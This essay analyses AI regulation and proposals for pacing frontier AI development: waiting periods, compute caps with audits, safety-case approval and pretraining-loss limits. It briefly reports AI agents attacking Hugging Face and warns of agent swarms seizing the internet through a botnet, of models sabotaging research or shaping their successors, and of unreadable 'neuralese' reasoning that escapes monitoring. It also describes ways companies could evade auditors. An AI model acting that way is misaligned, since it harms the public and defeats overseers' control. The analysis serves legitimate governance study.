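The consulting firm Deloitte surveyed 500 managers who deal with AI at German companies. It headed its report, *Scepticism towards EU AI Act*, with the claim that German companies see the new regulation "as an obstacle to AI development". The report came out in September 2024, a month after the Act came into force and before any of its duties applied, so the managers were giving an expectation rather than evidence that the Act slows AI.

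Many of the managers also knew little about what the Act would require. According to Tech Monitor, 48.6% of the companies hadn't seriously engaged with implementing it, and only 26.2% had started actively preparing. About 36% felt well prepared. The foreword to Deloitte's *AI Act Survey 2024* (2024) describes "a certain regulatory fatigue" after many other new digital laws, so some of the scepticism may have been about regulation in general. Deloitte sells advice on complying with such laws, so it has a commercial reason to draw attention to companies that aren't ready.

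These companies mostly use AI or build products with it, which is a larger problem for anyone interested in AGI. If the Act made a German manufacturer wait a year before using AI to screen job applicants, its manager could truthfully report a long delay even though no frontier laboratory had lost any research time. A survey of ordinary American companies about SB 53 would be even less informative, because nearly all of them would be exempt.

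Asking the frontier laboratories directly would solve that problem, but they have an interest in the answer. A company could benefit from reporting long delays if it wants weaker rules, or short ones if it wants to seem responsible. Their staff may also not know how much a law has slowed them. People are bad at judging how fast they would have worked under different conditions, and METR (2026) warns that this affects surveys about AI's effect on productivity. In its 2025 trial, programmers' estimates of how AI had affected their speed were too favourable by about 40 percentage points. Researchers estimating the effect of a law would have to make the same kind of judgement, and could be wrong by as much in either direction.

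Recorded dates would be more reliable than opinions about whether regulation slows progress. A laboratory could record when each model finished training, when its own researchers were first allowed to use it, and how much of that time they spent waiting for a legally required review. An outside evaluator could check those records to see how long the review delayed the model, without guessing how fast the work would otherwise have gone.

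## Proposals to limit the pace directly

No AI law now in force limits how fast a laboratory may improve its models. Many people in the industry have asked for such limits since mid-2026. They call the idea pacing, which means letting capability continue to rise, but slowly enough for safety work to keep up. Unlike most rules on current products, pacing is meant to slow research, so the useful questions are how much each proposal would delay progress and how easily a company could avoid it.

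### From the pause letter to the White House Accord

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but none did. The heads of the leading laboratories hadn't signed it, and one signatory, Elon Musk, launched his own AI company that year.

In the next letter, from late July 2026 and quoted by the AI Futures Project, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools" for controlling the speed of automated AI development. They did not ask for a slowdown itself.

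Two industry leaders soon called directly for a slowdown. Constantin (2026) notes in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* that Pachocki did so on the day OpenAI reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Amodei gave two reasons in his September essay. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This forecast is based largely on one incident, but Amodei adds that milder ones have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

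He proposed three steps: evaluators inside every frontier company, common standards and limits on pace among democratic countries, and then an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

On 29 September, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement by six firms on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the companies accepted four layers of oversight, with internal and external audits, and that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding.

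Those commitments don't limit speed, and in Gan's model they leave the incentive to race unchanged. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a law that would set a speed limit on AI that improves AI and a broader limit on the pace of the frontier. It would also require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. He still rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

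### What a limit has to change

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) argues that a rule can slow AI development only by reducing an input, such as compute or the labour of people and AI agents, or by imposing a safeguard that makes a company use its inputs less efficiently. The paper's example of such a safeguard is avoiding "neuralese", in which a model reasons in a form that people can't read. A company that gave up neuralese might get less capability from the same chips, but its staff could still monitor the model's reasoning.

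People who already support oversight now also want direct limits on the pace of AI development, because audits that run alongside research and bans on particular products both leave a laboratory with nearly all its chips, staff and AI agents working on its next model.

### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside a company but for an outside organisation. Anthropic has said it will take evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have. Their job will be to verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures such as the share of research that AI leads. Amodei also wants them to examine how a company trains its models, because a check of the finished model could miss a problem in its training. By November, Anthropic had started working with embedded evaluators.

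A company could evade outside evaluators by hiding a project from them or by controlling what they publish. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's assessment, for example. As long as the arrangement is voluntary, a company can also end it, which is one reason Amodei wants governments to require it of every frontier developer.

The evaluators wouldn't slow research by themselves. But someone has to check whether a company is obeying a limit, and under most of the proposals below, the evaluators or auditors with similar access would do so.

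### A speed limit on AI that builds AI

Amodei's speed limit works like the review before internal use described earlier. After a company finishes training a model, there is a waiting period during which staff may test the model but may not use it to develop more capable AI. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, while Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days.

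If AGI is four model generations away, four waits of 14 days could delay it by at most 56 days, and not at all if researchers have two weeks of other necessary work to do during each wait. Four waits of 90 days could delay it by up to 360 days, or by 180 if researchers have 45 days of such work during each wait. Anthropic's voluntary limit is a useful trial of the procedure, but it probably won't slow the company much.

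Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Under Gan's formula for a complete halt, stopping all the company's research for six weeks would cause a delay of only about 15 days by the end of his 18-month period. Its other research presumably continued, so the real delay is likely to be shorter.

The AI Futures Project suggests a much longer wait, perhaps nine months. Anthropic's last two Fable models each came out less than three months after the one before, so at that rate its researchers would be working with a model three or four releases old. The project sees the wait as also useful for delaying the point at which a sufficiently capable model could sabotage AI research or shape its successor to suit its own aims.

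To enforce a waiting period, an evaluator needs to know when training ended and what the model has done since, and both are hard to determine. A company could train a model continuously and never declare it finished, or describe research as ordinary software engineering. It could also have the new model produce training data for an older one that staff are free to use. A workable law would have to start the waiting period at a stage of training whose date companies can't postpone by how they describe it, and cover the new model's outputs as well as the model.

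### Caps on the research share of compute

A company can't do much research without chips, so Larsen and Dean propose a four-step plan to limit the share of chips used to make AI more capable.

1. The company logs every job it runs, with the chip-hours used, who started the job, and which model, code or data it involved.
2. It converts different chips to a common unit and sorts the jobs, using AI and human reviewers. Anything with a positive effect on capabilities counts as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety.
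3. It publishes the totals, for example every two weeks, with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it classed as non-capabilities work.
4. An independent auditor verifies the disclosure.

The cap comes on top of this reporting. The table gives their example of a company before and after.

| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
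| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

They also count customer work that the company later trains on, which brings the capabilities share to 66% in the first case and 20% in the second.

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", the point at which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. Gan's formula gives a similar delay. If a company would otherwise finish in 18 months with 66% of its compute on research, cutting that share to 15% delays it by about nine months. Gan took the 18-month figure from the same research group, so the result checks the arithmetic more than it independently supports the estimate. Larsen and Dean think a year most likely won't be enough to prevent an AI takeover, so they would use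 it to set up a more durable system.

The random sample in step 3 is a clever part of the plan because a company has to publish a new one every two weeks. Suppose the company hides capabilities research in 2% of the compute it classes as non-capabilities work. A single sample of 30 projects, drawn in proportion to compute, would miss all of the hidden work about 55% of the time, but the chance that all 13 samples in half a year would miss it is about 1 in 2,600. The weakness is that an auditor may not recognise a capabilities project if the company's description disguises it.

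Larsen and Dean say that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown. Two of the evasions they worry about most are using compute outside the company's own records and misclassifying capabilities work. Neither requires an outright lie, since researchers under a cap have a strong incentive to see their own project as safety research. They argue that with extra measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of the company's total compute, a 15% cap could in effect be 21%, and the delay under Gan's formula would fall from nine months to seven.

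They recommend putting the disclosures in documents where false statements are punishable, at first the safety framework that SB 53 already requires and later financial filings. A chief executive who could be liable for the figures would want to be sure they were accurate.

The AI Futures Project proposed an earlier version in August. Companies would spend at least 70% of their compute on outside customers and 25% on safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else. They would publish the code and outputs of the safety research, with limited exceptions. Auditors would then not have to judge whether a project is really about safety, because a company gains little from a discovery that its rivals can read. With research at 5%, Gan's laboratories take 33 months instead of 18. Requiring companies to spend 100% on customers would amount to a pause, which the project sees as a stopgap.

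A cap like this is also easy to reverse, because a company that left the agreement could move its chips back to research and make up some of the lost time.

### Approval by safety case

All of these limits are indirect ways of trying to reduce risk. The alternative is to regulate risk directly. A developer would write a safety case, which is an evidence-based argument that its model's risk is acceptable, and independent assessors would judge it. If they rejected it, the developer would have to improve its safeguards or wait.

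The AI Futures Project gives a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per month as an example of a limit. This is much lower than the roughly 7% a month implied by a 75% chance of catastrophe over 18 months, but it doesn't cap the total risk. At a steady 1% a month, the total reaches 17% after 18 months and 45% after five years. A slower route to AGI would therefore need a lower monthly limit to be equally safe.

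Unlike a compute cap, this approach rewards developers for being careful. The AI Futures Project gives the example of companies agreeing to use algorithms that are ten times less efficient but safer, because this would lower every company's measured risk. A company with a convincing safety case could also move fast, giving researchers capable models to use in their safety work.

The project estimates that safety-case approval would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. Both figures are judgements rather than measurements. At 1% a month, the cumulative risk would take more than four years to reach 40%, so the estimate presumably allows for assessors misjudging the risk.

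The assessors could get it badly wrong, because there is no accepted method for measuring a 1% chance of something that has never happened. Two honest assessors' estimates might differ by a factor of ten. A company that could choose its own assessor would have reason to pick the more lenient one, and a government could pressure assessors to pass a company it favoured or fail one it disfavoured. The project admits that this subjectivity makes its preferred system less robust to "government malice and/or incompetence" than the cruder limits, which rest on things an auditor can count.

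### Limits on pretraining loss

In November 2026, Pachocki proposed that laboratories agree on "common limits" based on a model's pretraining loss and other measurements. They would promise not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. Pachocki argues that the many techniques used in modern AI mostly harness the intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of data. Pretraining loss measures how well that process has worked.

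Laboratories would first need to use the same test. OpenAI's figures cover 13 models measured on text from the company's own codebase, according to Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, which other laboratories can't use. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset, but point out that Pachocki doesn't say who would judge the results.

He acknowledges that laboratories' figures are hard to compare, that a given loss doesn't correspond to any particular dangerous ability, that the measure ignores improvements made after pretraining, and that nobody knows how low loss can go.

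Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but raised three objections to using loss as a limit. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes all three.

Loss does not measure what reinforcement learning adds. This point expands on a problem that Pachocki had already conceded, and Kaplan quantified it. The table combines scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index with losses reported by Faisal (2026), *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. A lower loss means better prediction.

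| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

**Companies could easily cheat** by changing how they train a model so that its loss looks worse, without making the model weaker. Larsen and colleagues give an extreme example. If a model gives the letter Z a probability of zero, a single Z in the test text makes its loss infinite, yet a model could be extremely capable without ever using that letter. An auditor would catch this trick at once, but would find it harder to object if a company changed how it splits text into pieces, or trained its model to predict several pieces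 at a time, because the company might have good reasons for doing so.

**A limit would push work into reinforcement learning.** Kaplan considers this the more dangerous part of training because a model's behaviour is more likely to drift from what people intend. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and says it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

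The first objection is strong enough to rule out loss as the only limit. If Ivanov's result for open-weight models carries over to closed ones, a cap on loss could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Larsen and colleagues fear that existing pretrained models may already be good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through reinforcement learning, and could then build smarter systems despite the cap.

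But no current law comes close to halving the speed of progress. Kaplan's comparisons also use models from 2024 and early 2025, when large-scale reinforcement learning was new and pretraining was improving slowly. OpenAI's loss has been falling much faster since early 2026, so a cap might restrain the company more now than those comparisons suggest. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who doubted that loss was exactly the right measure for pacing but thought it much better than compute alone, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

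Larsen and colleagues would also restrict research on better pretraining methods, to reduce the overhang of unused methods that would build up under a loss limit. They support Pachocki's limit even without this restriction.

Kaplan would keep tracking loss and add three measures: the capability of the finished model, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. This position is milder than Faisal's report that Kaplan said the brake "would not work". Like Kaplan, Lorica thinks that monitoring and AI's share of the work deserve at least as much attention as the usual measures of performance.

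### Undefined terms and commercial interests

The proposals differ so much that two people who both support pacing may want incompatible laws. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that nobody knows what pacing means concretely, so opponents can attack supporters for things they don't want, and supporters can promise benefits that no mechanism would deliver. He is right that pacing is easier to defend as a slogan than as any particular mechanism. But he also expects governments to try pacing at some point, and warns that they will adopt a flawed version if nobody has worked out a better one. That is a good argument for publishing rough proposals early, as Larsen and Dean say they have done.

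Leading companies might also profit from a limit. In Larsen and Dean's example, the share of compute used to serve customers rises from 19% to 51%, so a company would spend less on research and have more to sell. If rivals agreed on a limit privately, the arrangement would look much like a cartel. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support.

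Capping every company's research at the same share of its compute could also protect the leader. Suppose a smaller company has half the leader's compute. If the leader uses 30% of its compute for research, the smaller company can match it by using 60%. Under a 15% cap for both, the smaller company can do only half as much research as the leader. A regulator could reduce this problem by applying the cap only to the largest companies, but it would then have to stop the others from racing ahead.

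Investors didn't seem worried by Anthropic's plan, since the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei published it. They may have expected limits to help the company, or thought that 14 days would cost it very little. Neither explanation shows that the proposals are insincere, but the companies have a stake in the limits, which is a good reason to let someone else set them and check the figures.

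### The cost in lost benefits

Delay could also cause deaths. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent half of those deaths, a limit that postponed this by a year would lead to about 30 million more deaths, equal to roughly 0.4% of everyone alive today. Among people now living, the delay would prevent more deaths than it caused, on average, if it reduced the chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone by more than about 0.4 percentage points.

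The AI Futures Project's authors expect safety-case approval to reduce risk by 35 percentage points. If a one-year delay could achieve that, accepting the delay would be an easy choice. If the actual reduction were a hundredth of that, the delay would save about as many lives as were lost because of it. Most of the disagreement over lost benefits therefore comes from disagreement about how large the danger is and whether a given limit would reduce it at all.

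The harm may be smaller than this example suggests, because people would keep the models they already have. Under a compute cap, hospitals and scientists could even use them more, since more chips would be available to customers. Treatments that can be developed with today's models wouldn't be delayed, so the harm would fall on people who need discoveries that require more capable ones.

### Whether anyone will slow down

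Sceptics of these proposals have plenty of evidence so far. Laboratories ignored the 2023 letter, the Accord contains no limit on speed, and Anthropic's waiting period is less than a quarter of the shortest one Amodei wants the law to require. A company that slows down alone mostly just falls behind its competitors, and many politicians fear that a country that did so would fall behind China.

Amodei answers that good practices spread. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This may well work for practices that require little sacrifice, but a long delay in research is a large one, and a rival might prefer to lose a few recruits.

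Verified disclosure is a more promising reply. A company may be willing to slow down if it can see that its rivals have, and the reports Larsen and Dean propose would let it check every two weeks. Fudenberg and Koh similarly find that restraint is easier to sustain when firms notice quickly that a rival has started racing. Disclosure would still fail if the companies thought the danger was small.

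A government could also order AI companies to slow down. The AI Futures Project believes that the United States could do this now "with essentially no further preparation", although preparation would make it cheaper and more effective. If so, the main obstacle is political. A president who wants above all to win the AI race is unlikely to impose a limit unless something changes his mind.

Limiting the pace of AI development might appeal even to people who want AGI as soon as possible, because it could make progress faster in the long run. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) summarizes the argument as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". For example, pacing could prevent a disaster that would have led governments to ban the research. If pacing delayed AGI by one year and such a ban would last ten, pacing would bring AGI forward on average as long as it reduced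 the chance of a ban by more than ten percentage points.

That is a large reduction to expect from any of these limits, and the history of nuclear power only partly supports the fear behind the argument, since American reactor orders had collapsed before the accident at Three Mile Island. The argument is stronger for a short delay. If pacing delayed progress by only two months, lowering the chance of a ten-year ban by less than two percentage points would be enough to make up for the lost time.
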